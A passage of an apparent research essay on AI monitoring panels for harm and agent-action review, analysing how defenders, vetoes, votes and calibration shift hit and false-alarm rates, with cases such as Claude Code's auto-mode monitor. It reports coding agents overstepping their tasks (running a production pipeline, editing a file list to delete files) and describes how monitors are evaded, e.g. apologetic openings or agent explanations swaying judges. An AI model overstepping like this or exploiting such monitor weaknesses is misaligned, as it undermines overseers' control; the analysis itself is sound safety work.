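Widyasari and colleagues also trained the code author, VulTrial's defender, on examples from 50 pairs of functions. It went from accepting two suspected flaws for every one it disputed to disputing four for every one it accepted. VulTrial's hit rate fell from 59.8% to 20.9%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 52.6% to 15.9%. The training made the panel far more lenient (c rose from −0.16 to 0.90) but no better at telling vulnerable code from harmless code (d' was 0.18 before and 0.19 after).

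The training examples came from correct outputs. While generating them, the researchers told the code author which functions were vulnerable and asked it not to deny real flaws. The trained defender still learned mainly to doubt accusations. An operator who trained an advocate on successful defences might get the same result, even if every defence in the training data was justified.

Jeong and Lee instead made the lawyer milder. On the same cases, the judge then convicted 31.6% of innocent defendants and, as the F1 score implies, about 95% of guilty ones. This gives a d' of roughly 2.2, close to the 2.3 of the judge alone and well above the 1.5 with the forceful lawyer. With the milder lawyer, the judge lost fewer correct convictions for each false one avoided than with the forceful lawyer.

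The effect of a lawyer also depends heavily on the judge. Jeong and Lee added their lawyer to a model that other researchers had trained on artificial examples to recognise innocence. Alone, this model convicted 97.6% of the guilty and 47.6% of the innocent. With the lawyer, it convicted 0.4% of each. The first judge also acquitted too readily when the researchers removed the three-stage structure but kept the lawyer, convicting 32% of the guilty and 35% of the innocent, slightly worse than guessing. An operator who changes the deciding judge's model or instructions should therefore measure the lawyer's effect again, since a lawyer that prevented a fifth of correct convictions before the change might prevent nearly all of them afterwards.

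### A defender or just another agent

*OBJECTION!* controls for the effect of simply adding another agent. When Jeong and Lee replaced the lawyer with a critic that only checked whether the reasoning was sound, the judge still convicted 98% of the guilty, but its false convictions rose from 38.8% to 56.4%. They suggest that ordinary critics tend to accept the prosecution's account. The critic, which had no assigned side, did not make the judge more lenient, so the leniency came from the lawyer's instructions to argue for the defendant, not from the additional reading.

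The accuser matters just as much in VulTrial. A single GPT-4o judge had a hit rate of only 19.1% and a false-alarm rate of 16.6%. When the security researcher listed suspected flaws for the review board, with no defender or moderator, the rates rose to 76.3% and 71.0%. The decision threshold, c, fell from 0.92 to −0.64, while sensitivity, d', rose only from 0.10 to 0.16. The accuser made a very lenient judge very suspicious, and the defender then reversed much of that change. The complete system got twice as many pairs entirely right as the single judge, but much of that improvement came from the accuser and defender moving the threshold in opposite directions, which left it near the middle.

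One version kept the defender and dropped only the moderator. All four of its published figures are identical to those of a different configuration in another of the paper's experiments, so one set is probably a copying error. If this version's figures are correct, its hit rate of 15.9% and false-alarm rate of 15.0% would mean that the defender dominates a board that gets no neutral summary.

Removing an agent can shift the balance of errors even when no agent is assigned a side. *PhishDebate* (2025) describes a system that detects fraudulent websites with four specialist agents that examine the web address, the page's code, its wording and any imitation of a brand. The complete panel missed 8 fraudulent sites. Without the web address specialist, it missed 24. Without the page code specialist, it missed about 12 but wrongly flagged only 42 legitimate sites, the fewest of any version. A similar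 shift after removing a "prosecutor" would therefore not be enough to show that adversarial roles affect errors.

### Longer debates

Longer debate made the VulTrial panel more suspicious, even though it gave the defender more chances to raise doubts. Between one round and three, the hit rate rose from 57.5% to 63.2% and the false-alarm rate from 47.1% to 56.1%, while d' fell from 0.26 to 0.18. The security researcher dropped some of its accusations, but the code author accepted three flaws for every one it disputed, up from 1.7, which contributed to the rise in both rates.

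CourtGuard also became less lenient in its second round, even though the defender speaks last in each round. On 1,785 responses from eight test sets, the second round gave the Llama version 33 more hits and 10 more false alarms, and the GPT-OSS version 21 more hits and 17 more false alarms. The ability to tell harmful responses from harmless ones hardly changed, with d' rising from 2.19 to 2.22 on Llama and from 2.09 to 2.13 on GPT-OSS. On the 850 responses that people had labelled for the project, d' rose from 2.47 to 2.74 for the Llama version but did not improve for the GPT-OSS version.

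Both defenders' instructions let them make concessions. A defender that had to argue for restraint to the end might pull the panel the other way with every round, but neither experiment tested this. The small fall in kappa that Lin and colleagues saw after the third round doesn't show whether this happens, because it could reflect a change in either kind of error.

### Real acquittals and fraudulent emails

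The lawyer's poor result for discrimination came from a test in which researchers created the innocent cases by rewriting guilty ones. Such cases may contain artificial clues that a judge can find without help. Jeong and Lee therefore also collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean criminal courts, where evidence of innocence is often buried in an account that supports the prosecution. The lawyer's side looks much stronger on these cases.

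| System, all on Qwen-2.5-7B | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge without lawyer | 90.0% | 84.5% | 0.27 | −1.15 |
| Round-table debate | 94.7% | 43.0% | 1.79 | −0.72 |
| OBJECTION with lawyer | 68.7% | 16.7% | 1.45 | 0.24 |

The simple judge convicted nearly everybody, while the complete OBJECTION system, which includes a lawyer, separated the guilty from the innocent far better. This would be expected if adversarial roles improve accuracy when a panel overlooks innocent explanations. But other parts of the system also help, because OBJECTION without its lawyer convicted 38.8% of the innocent on the rewritten cases, compared with 56.4% for the simple judge. The round-table debate, in which several agents discussed the case without assigned sides, separated the guilty from the innocent at least as well as the system with a lawyer and kept far more of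 the correct convictions.

The benefit also varied with the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, d' rose from 0.46 to 0.97, but the complete system flagged more harmless cases, as well as more harmful ones, than the simple judge, which had missed 45% of the harmful cases. On Gemma-2-9B, d' fell slightly, from 0.98 to 0.88, and the hit rate dropped from 99% to 64%. Across the three models and three data sets, the complete system flagged fewer harmful and fewer harmless cases in eight of the nine comparisons. The threshold for flagging a case therefore changed far more consistently than discrimination did.

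Jeong and Lee report false-conviction rates for two commercial models, but not how often the models missed harmful cases. On the real cases, the complete system lowered the false-conviction rate from 76.8% to 62.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 59.7% to 58.5% with GPT-4.1-mini. Without the miss rates, we can't rule out that even the larger drop is due entirely to leniency.

Police investigators rated the arguments in 50 of the real cases and gave the lawyer 4.86 out of 5 for keeping to the facts. Invented excuses therefore probably don't account for most of the lost convictions, and an accurate plea can also persuade a judge to let a guilty person go.

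A defender does not always lower the hit rate much. In *Debate-Driven Multi-Agent LLMs for Phishing Email Detection*, Nguyen, Childress and Yin (2025) had one agent argue that each email was fraudulent, a second argue that it was legitimate, and a third judge. They report accuracy and F1 rather than hit rate, but one of their five email sets contains only fraudulent emails, so accuracy on that set equals the hit rate. The judge caught between 98.2% and 99.3% of those emails, depending on the models used.

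These emails were of a familiar kind, and the sets are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training. A defender can say little in defense of such emails, and a second agent argues for an alarm throughout. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the judge without the debate or without the defender. A single judge might have caught just as many, and the defender may have prevented some false alarms or had no effect.

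## Advice, vote or veto: how much power the restraint role has

The defenders in VulTrial and CourtGuard could argue for restraint, but another agent gave the verdict. An operator could also give a restraint role a vote, or let it veto other judges' alarms. The role's effect on the panel's errors depends on this choice as well as on its instructions.

### The arithmetic of votes and vetoes

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful cases and 10% of harmless ones, like panel A. The operator adds a second judge with the same rates and raises an alarm only when both flag a case. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, the rates multiply. The panel flags 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the harmful cases and 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the harmless ones. It is more accurate than the single judge, with d' up from 2.56 to 3.20, and also more lenient, with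 c up from 0 to 0.72. If the operator had instead raised the first judge's threshold until its false-alarm rate was 1%, it would have caught only 59% of the harmful cases.

The operator could instead let either judge raise an alarm alone. The panel would then miss only the 1% of harmful cases that both judges miss, but it would flag 19% of the harmless ones. Its d' would again be 3.20, but c would be −0.72. The second judge adds the same information under either voting rule, and the rule determines whether the panel uses it to avoid false alarms or to avoid misses.

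In the table, every judge who considers the evidence has the same rates of 90% and 10%, and all errors are independent except the copy's.

| Panel | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Two judges, both must agree | 81% | 1% | 3.20 | 0.72 |
| Two judges, either can raise an alarm | 99% | 19% | 3.20 | −0.72 |
| Three judges, majority vote | 97.2% | 2.8% | 3.82 | 0 |
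| Two judges and a restraint vote, majority vote | 81% | 1% | 3.20 | 0.72 |
| One judge and a perfect copy | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| One judge and a reviewer who cancels 30% of alarms at random | 63% | 7% | 1.81 | 0.57 |

A restraint vote adds no information, so in a panel of three the operator could get the same result by dropping the role and requiring both other judges to agree. If an operator added an ordinary judge and a restraint vote to a single judge at the same time, false alarms would fall from 10% to 1% and d' would rise. The whole gain in discrimination would come from the ordinary judge, though the operator might credit the restraint role. With a third ordinary judge instead of the restraint vote, the panel would catch 97% of harmful cases rather than 81%, with about two more false alarms per 100 harmless cases.

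A restraint vote matters less in a larger panel. Five ordinary judges deciding by majority would catch 99.1% of harmful cases and flag 0.9% of harmless ones. Replacing one judge with a restraint vote would lower those rates to 94.8% and 0.4%. The panel would miss about four more of every 100 harmful cases, compared with 16 more in the smaller panel.

A veto is more powerful than a vote, and a restraint role that had one would cancel all of the panel's alarms. A veto therefore makes sense only for a reviewer who can also confirm alarms, and that reviewer has to be selective. A reviewer who cancels 30% of alarms regardless of whether they are correct makes the panel both more lenient and less accurate, because blatant cases are cancelled as often as doubtful ones. Raising the alarm threshold would instead remove the weakest alarms first.

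For the judge in the table, a reviewer that cancels half of the false alarms improves d' only if it cancels fewer than about 9% of the true alarms. If it cancels 80% of the false alarms, that limit rises to 23%. Beyond these limits, the operator would do better to raise the first judge's threshold.

Votes and vetoes discard information, because a judge who is barely convinced counts as much as one who is certain. If the two judges gave graded scores, the operator could average them and set one threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, averaging would catch about 90% of harmful cases, compared with 81% when both judges must vote for an alarm.

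### Judges that make the same mistakes

A perfect copy of the first judge votes the same way in every case, so it changes nothing, whether an alarm needs one vote or two. Real judges fall between copies and independent judges. If r is the correlation between two judges' verdicts on harmful cases, the share that both flag is

H² + r × H(1 − H)

The same formula with F in place of H gives the share of harmless cases that both judges flag. If r is 0.5 for both kinds of case, a panel whose two judges must agree catches 85.5% of harmful cases and flags 5.5% of harmless ones. Its d' is 2.66, so the correlation removes about 85% of the gain that an independent second judge would bring. The first judge alone, with its threshold raised to give the same false-alarm rate, would catch 83% of harmful cases.

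A second reading by the same model can add little because its verdicts are often nearly the same as the first. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 models which of two chatbot responses was safer. When they repeated the test at temperature zero, GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict on 5.7% of the pairs, and the other models changed fewer.

Different models can also share a bias. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant added an apology to the start of a response and asked 11 judges to compare it with the otherwise identical original. The two versions were equally safe, but nine of the judges favored the one with the apology, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. These judges came from four companies' model families.

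The researchers then formed three juries that decided by majority vote. The best one combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because Claude and Llama had opposite biases about the order of the two responses. It was much harder to mislead than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Claude and Llama both favored apologies when judging alone, which probably explains why the majority vote did not remove that bias.

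These models are older and compared pairs of responses instead of raising alarms, so the size of the bias may not be the same in a monitoring panel. A harmful response that opens with an apology could still get past several judges at once, and a restraint advocate could make this worse by citing the apology as evidence of a refusal. A restraint vote would not offset the bias the way a judge with the opposite bias would, because it would oppose alarms about apologetic and unapologetic responses alike.

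### When other agents advise the judge

A restraint role that only advises has as much power as the deciding judge gives it, from none if the judge ignores every plea to an effective veto if the judge always gives in. Advice can also backfire, as it did when Nemeth's devil's advocates left people with more arguments for their original view.

Early systems in which agents advised one another did well. Yu describes ChatEval (2024), in which agents with different personas discuss a text before rating it. Its ratings correlated with human ratings about 10–16% better than a single judge's did, though the benefit shrank when all the agents had the same persona. Raising every score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation, so uniform leniency can't explain this gain.

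DEBATE (2024), the system with a fault-finding critic, outperformed earlier single judges at rating summaries and conversations. CourtEval (2025) adds a defender that argues for the text after the critic, and the judge that gave the first score then revises it. CourtEval outperformed earlier methods on the same kinds of text. However, comparing whole systems doesn't show how much the defender contributed, and none of these tasks involved harm.

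ChatEval's method did worse in a later test. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare answers to 650 questions, then compare them again in reverse order. A judge was inconsistent if its preference depended on the order. The table shows how often judges were inconsistent when the answers clearly differed in quality (easy) and when they were similar (hard).

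| Judges | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three strong models, alone | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Vote of the three strong models | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Best of three weaker models, alone | 13.3% | 41.5% |
| Vote of the three weaker models | 11.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, alone | 12.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ChatEval discussion | 33.4% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, alone | 18.0% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, ChatEval discussion | 26.1% | 51.8% |

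Voting helped slightly, while discussion usually made the judges much less consistent. The one exception, Qwen3-30B on hard comparisons, is doubtful. In Feng and colleagues' main results, that model working alone was inconsistent on only 41.3% of hard comparisons, and compared with that figure, discussion made it less consistent too.

However, the voting panels combined different models, while each discussion used copies of one model, so the gap may partly reflect the lack of variety in the discussions. Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would be perfectly consistent. Still, the more consistent single models generally made fewer errors on questions with known answers.

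Wit and Pang (2025), in *Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models*, counted both kinds of error. They collected 390 chatbot responses to each of three jailbreaks and had a system based on GPT-3.5 decide which to block. In the simplest version, one agent judged each response. In the largest, one agent analysed the response's intention, another guessed the user's original request, and a third gave the verdict.

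The paper reports that extra agents increased "false positives", but it uses this term for harmful responses that the system approved. In a harm monitor these are misses, so the table converts the paper's counts.

| Jailbreak | Agents | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterDan | 1 | 95.7% | 73.0% | 1.10 | −1.16 |
| | 3 | 73.3% | 1.1% | 2.91 | 0.84 |
| JB | 1 | 97.2% | 62.9% | 1.58 | −1.12 |
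| | 3 | 35.3% | 10.9% | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Original | 1 | 97.4% | 13.5% | 3.04 | −0.42 |
| | 3 | 78.4% | 1.0% | 3.11 | 0.77 |

The larger system was more lenient on all three jailbreaks, although nobody had told any of its agents to argue for restraint. Discrimination rose sharply on one jailbreak, fell on another and hardly changed on the third. Extra agents do not always increase leniency. In Jeong and Lee's experiment, a neutral critic made the judge convict more people. But an operator who tested a restraint role without a neutral adviser for comparison might blame the role for leniency that a neutral adviser would also have caused.

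The analysts may have supplied innocent explanations without being asked. When one response listed programming languages used to write malware, the three-agent system described the response's intention as "educational and informative". The comparison is weaker because GPT-4.1 supplied the labels treated as correct, some of which are debatable, and because the single agent's instructions included an example of a rejected response, which may have made it more likely to reject others.

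### A second check that can only cancel alarms

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a widely used veto. The agent runs commands on a user's computer, and by default it used to ask the user for permission first. In auto mode, an AI monitor gives or refuses permission instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works.

Some actions skip the monitor, including reading files and editing files inside the user's project. Most others, such as shell commands, go to a first check that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags an action, a second check receives the same material, with only the final instruction changed to ask for careful reasoning, and can confirm or cancel the alarm. Actions that the first check clears go ahead without a second check.

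Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 tool calls by its own employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, where the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on employees' actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on artificial data theft | 1.8% | 5.7% |
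| d' (overeager actions) | 2.88 | 3.61 |
| c (overeager actions) | −0.07 | 0.85 |

The second check canceled about 95% of the false alarms and 11% of the correct alarms about overeager actions. Both d' and c rose, as they do when a second judge with partly independent errors must agree. If Anthropic had raised the first check's threshold until its false-alarm rate was 0.4%, the monitor would have caught about 59% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for the two checks together. The checks' judgments therefore differ substantially, even though both read the same material. The instruction to reason apparently made a large difference.

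The measured miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 overeager actions, so it is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%, and with a d' from 3.2 to 4.0. The size of the rise in misses is uncertain because it amounts to only five or six actions, but its direction is certain because a check that can only cancel alarms cannot reduce misses.

The gain in discrimination also depends on the assumption of equal spreads. If dangerous actions vary more than harmless ones, with s at 0.6 as in the baggage studies, a higher threshold alone would have kept the hit rate at about 77%, and the sample is too small to distinguish that from 83%. The artificial attempts give better evidence, because the two checks caught 94.3% of them, while a higher threshold would have caught 79% assuming equal spreads, or 91% with s at 0.6. All these estimates take false alarms from one set of actions and hits from another,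 so they could overstate discrimination if the employees' harmless actions were unusually easy to recognise.

If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second check would prevent about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions and let through one more overeager action. A single false alarm does little harm here, because the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way. But 850 interruptions per 10,000 actions might persuade users to switch the monitor off. Whether one more miss is acceptable depends on how much damage the action does, which could range from deleting a scratch file to deleting a company's database.

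### Excuses the monitor accepts

The second check has no assigned side, so it is not a restraint role. The monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations, the closest thing to an advocate, so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something dangerous. When the company restored the explanations along with the results of earlier commands, the monitor did worse on overeager actions. This fits the premise that arguments sway judges whether or not they are true, though the extra length or the command results could also have caused the decline.

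In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An advocate for restraint would point to apparent consent in every case, and a judge that already gives it too much weight would probably miss more.

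Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's monitor with human reviewers. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that they refused.

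Based on these counts, if either auto mode or the reviewer could block a command, together they would stop 943 of the 1,053 (89.6%), hardly more than auto mode alone. If both had to agree to a block, they would stop only 137 (13%). The inattentive reviewer would therefore make almost no difference if allowed only to add alarms, but would cause the monitor to miss most of these commands if allowed to cancel alarms.

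The testers also became less careful as they approved more requests, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A human reviewer with a veto might tire in the same way if the first check sent them too many false alarms.

The study reports no false-alarm rate for the testers or auto mode, so nobody can calculate d' from it. A second result also lacks a false-alarm rate. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, created artificial attacks to test the monitor. The monitor missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The extra information could well have improved the monitor's discrimination, but a lower threshold would also have reduced misses.

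### Missing information

Claude Code's auto mode did no better than chance on deliberately ambiguous requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests that were unclear about their exact targets, such as a request to cancel old computing jobs when colleagues had jobs with similar names. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of the unauthorised ones (95% interval 74% to 87%).

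Part of the problem was that 93 of the actions were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it edited the list of files instead. These edits included 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions, so even a perfect monitor could have caught only 64%. A second check could not have caught these edits either, because it reviews only actions that the first check has flagged.

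The monitor did badly on the other 160 actions too. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which gives a d' of about −0.06. Between low-risk and high-risk systems, the block rate rose from 12% to 25% for unauthorised actions and from 9% to 35% for authorised ones. The monitor had lowered its threshold for blocking without getting better at recognising what the user had authorised.

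Ji and colleagues stress that these results don't contradict the 17% miss rate, because their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. They ran it in April 2026, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. Another AI model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. But no rule for combining the two checks can make up for the information they lacked. The monitor needed the results of the agent's earlier commands to tell whose job the agent was about to cancel, and the monitor's designers had withheld those results from both checks.

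Sometimes even the full conversation would not contain the answer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the August announcement, Willison (2026) imagines a software package whose instructions tell users to download model files before running its tests. The download command looks ordinary, but the program behind it steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

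*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with 102 dangerous tasks. Each was paired with a safe version that had the same request and command and differed only in the code behind the command. One safety model, TS-Guard, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the safe versions, so its d', which measures how well it told the two apart, was zero.

The researchers then varied what their own AI judge could see. When it read only the conversation, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the judge blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model also predicted what the command would do, harm fell to 3.9%, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the twins. Finally, they ran each command in an isolated copy of the system and showed the judge its actual effects. The judge then blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked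 only 1% of the twins, for a d' of about 3.3.

A restraint advocate's plea is more like the prediction than the report, because the advocate describes what is probably happening without having observed it. But the report did not help every judge equally, and even good evidence can make a weak judge more lenient. A weaker judge that received the report blocked 4.9% of safe twins instead of 53.9%, but let harm through in 33.3% of the dangerous tasks instead of 25.5%.

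A monitor that reads conversations can't safely test whether answering the pesticide question would lead to someone's death. But it may be able to check account records or earlier conversations. If these are available, the operator should probably give them to the judge before giving anyone a veto.

### Testing a veto before granting it

A veto is easier to test than a vote or a plea because it affects only cases that have already raised an alarm. At a base rate of 1%, panel A raises 1,080 alarms in 10,000 conversations, 90 of them true. The operator can have people label these 1,080 and then count how many true and false alarms the reviewer would cancel. This gives the share of true alarms the panel would lose, even if nobody knows how many harmful conversations it misses. To test a plea or an extra vote, the operator may also need to label conversations that raised no alarm, since a plea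 could lead the panel to raise new alarms and an extra vote could change the rule for raising one.

During the test, the operator can record the reviewer's decisions while letting every alarm through. If the reviewer canceled 80% of the false alarms and ten of the 90 true ones, it would lose 11% of the true alarms, well below the 23% limit for improving discrimination. With only 90 true alarms, the actual loss could be from about 6% to 19%, still below the limit. If the reviewer canceled only half of the false alarms, the limit would be 9%, which is within that range, so the operator would need more cases to know whether the veto helped.

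Once the veto takes effect, people should keep reading a random sample of the canceled alarms. Otherwise the reviewer's mistakes will go unrecorded, and the drop in alarms will look like success.

An operator can also exempt some alarms from the veto. In August 2026, Anthropic described a category of actions that auto mode must never approve, even if the user asks for them, such as sending the user's secrets to an outside address. Similarly, the operator of a harm monitor could let a reviewer cancel alarms about rude language but require a person to read every alarm about poisoning, however convincing the innocent explanation.

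## Whether a panel's scores stay calibrated after argument

Some operators act on a panel's scores as well as its verdicts. They might have a person read every conversation scored above 0.7 and consider calling the police only above 0.95. These rules depend on calibration, and a panel that ranks cases almost perfectly can still assign probabilities that are far too high or too low.

### Ten cases scored 0.8

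Suppose a panel gives each of ten conversations a score of 0.8, and eight of them are harmful. The scores are calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. Then an advocate argues for restraint.

If a panel scores ten cases at 0.8 and eight of them are harmful, its scores for those cases are calibrated. If a defender's plea then lowers every score the panel gives, these ten might fall to 0.6. The scores would then be too low, and the Brier score would rise from 0.16 to 0.20. If alarms start at 0.7, the panel would miss all eight harmful cases. But the cases would still be in the same order, so an operator who learns from labelled cases that 0.6 now corresponds to an 80% chance of harm could correct the scores.

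If the plea instead lowers only the scores of the two harmless cases, say to 0.2, the panel keeps its eight true alarms and drops both false ones. The ranking improves and the Brier score falls to 0.04. Calibration still gets worse, because all the cases left at 0.8 are harmful and none of those at 0.2 are. Recalibrating on labelled cases would move the 0.8 scores towards 1 and the 0.2 scores towards 0.

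| | Calibration error (reliability) | Brier score | Brier score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the plea | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| All ten lowered to 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Only the two harmless cases lowered to 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

Ten cases are too few to fit an adjustment, so the last column assumes that the same pattern holds in a large set. The calibration error is the same after both pleas, although only one helped. The operator can tell them apart by adjusting the scores with and without the advocate, then comparing the two Brier scores on fresh cases.

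### How severely models judge coding agents

Models differ in how severely they score the same material, even before any argument. In *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), Apollo Research had 16 models grade 2,904 records of AI coding sessions. An AI editor had inserted a failure into each record, such as an exposed password, an ignored instruction or an unauthorised deletion. The models scored the failure's severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm). Calibration here means agreement with a reference severity, because the scores are not probabilities.

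Several models set the reference scores by scoring, reviewing and correcting in stages. They knew which failure the editor had inserted. The researchers revised this procedure until it matched their own judgment in 99 of the 100 cases they checked by hand. A model could still do well in the test partly because it shares the biases of the models that set the reference scores.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give high scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 generally gave higher scores than the other judges, but on average their scores were at or below the reference. GPT-5.5 had the smallest average absolute error of any single model, at 0.9 points. Anthropic's Claude models tended to give low scores, but one of them, Opus 4.8, ranked the records best, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the reference.

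Apollo Research describes two cases in detail. In one, a user asked an agent only to fix a bug and write tests, but the agent ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. In the other, an agent saved a website token to a file after correctly noting that this type of token is public by design.

| | Production run | Public token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 8 | 2 |
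| Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 |
| Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 7 |

With an alert threshold of 7, Opus 4.8 would miss the production run. At 4, it would catch the run without flagging the token. No threshold would separate the two cases for GPT-5.5 or Sonnet 4.6, because each model gave both cases the same score. The company chose these cases to illustrate differences, so they are weak evidence of how often each model makes such mistakes.

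Claude models often noticed a violation and then discounted it heavily, especially when the work seemed local or internal. A restraint advocate would offer similar excuses, so it might strengthen a bias that a Claude judge already has.

Averaging the scores of different models reduced these errors more than running one model repeatedly, because a model's bias stays the same from run to run. The best group of three, with one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, reached a rank correlation of 0.92. This figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the group and measured it on the same data. Models from the same company often erred together, with error correlations of up to 0.78 between pairs of Claude models and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

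### Confidence before and after an argument

Arguing a side seems to make models more confident that they will win. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, the debaters privately stated their chance of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%, but it rose from 72.9% after the first speech to 83.3% after the third. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished above 75%.

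Even when models debated a copy of themselves and had been told their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence in winning rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Prompting models to consider why the opponent might win limited the rise to about three points, compared with ten or eleven in most other versions of the experiment.

These debaters were predicting whether they would win, not judging whether a claim was true. Still, the result is a reason not to treat an advocate's own risk score as a probability. In a system like Aetheria, where both advocates give such scores, the scores could diverge over several rounds without any new evidence.

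Round-table discussion can also make confidence less informative. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small model answer hard mathematics and science questions, then either discuss their answers or revise them alone. After discussion, copies of Qwen2.5-7B were on average 95% confident on the science questions but right 60% of the time. Their confidence was 1.4 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 4.2 points when they revised alone.

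This gap shrank after discussion for all three models on both sets of questions, but overconfidence rose in three of the six comparisons and fell in the other three.

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports slightly better results. In its debates about whether source texts supported a statement, the AUROC of the agents' confidence rose from 0.535 in the first round to 0.606 in the second, still not far above guessing. Second-round confidence correlated much more strongly with first-round confidence (0.69) than with correctness (0.10).

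For a monitoring panel, the deciding judge's calibration matters more than the advocates'. The best evidence comes from human judges. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two opposed AI advisers or a single adviser that was wrong half the time. The final Brier score was 0.231 with two advisers and 0.335 with one. Judges with one adviser did worse than if they had answered 50% every time, which would score 0.25. Both groups were overconfident, most of all when they were more than 80% sure.

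When the lone adviser was right, 75% of judges who had started out wrong switched to the right answer. But when it was wrong, 51% of judges who had started out right switched to the wrong one. On these figures, a restraint advocate could persuade a judge to dismiss many true alarms.

Other experiments with human judges had similar results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found a lower calibration error with debate than with consultancy, though judges who were 90% to 100% sure were overconfident in both. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the 28% of judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, while the others were right about 56% of the time. The confident judges were therefore too confident, but their confidence still helped identify which judgments were more likely to be right.

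There is less evidence on AI judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo gave overconfident probabilities when judging debates. It also agreed 72% of the time with a lone advocate who was right only half the time. Training on human judges' decisions made it more accurate and better calibrated. None of these experiments measured how a plea for restraint changes an AI harm judge's calibration, so an operator would have to test that.

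### Adjusting scores on labelled cases

A common way to correct scores is Platt scaling, which Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, applies to panels of AI judges. It works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and fits two numbers, a and b, to labelled cases:

log-odds of adjusted score = a × log-odds of original score + b

The number b moves every score in the same direction, which corrects a constant bias. If a is below 1, the formula also pulls extreme scores towards the middle, which corrects overconfidence. In the ten-case example, setting a to 1 and b to about 0.98 would turn 0.6 back into 0.8.

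The same correction can cancel a restraint vote. Li's method first weights each judge by its record on labelled cases. In 1,000 conversations of which ten are harmful, a judge who always votes against an alarm is right 990 times, so it gets a very large weight. Its vote would reduce a score of 0.8 to about 0.04. But the vote lowers the log-odds of every conversation by the same amount, about 4.5, so b can cancel it completely by adding that amount back.

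An ordinary judge with a poor record can still be useful. On four sets of paired answers, Li found that a panel of all the available judges gave better probabilities after adjustment than a panel of the five most accurate. If judges' errors are independent, a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the panel can reverse its vote.

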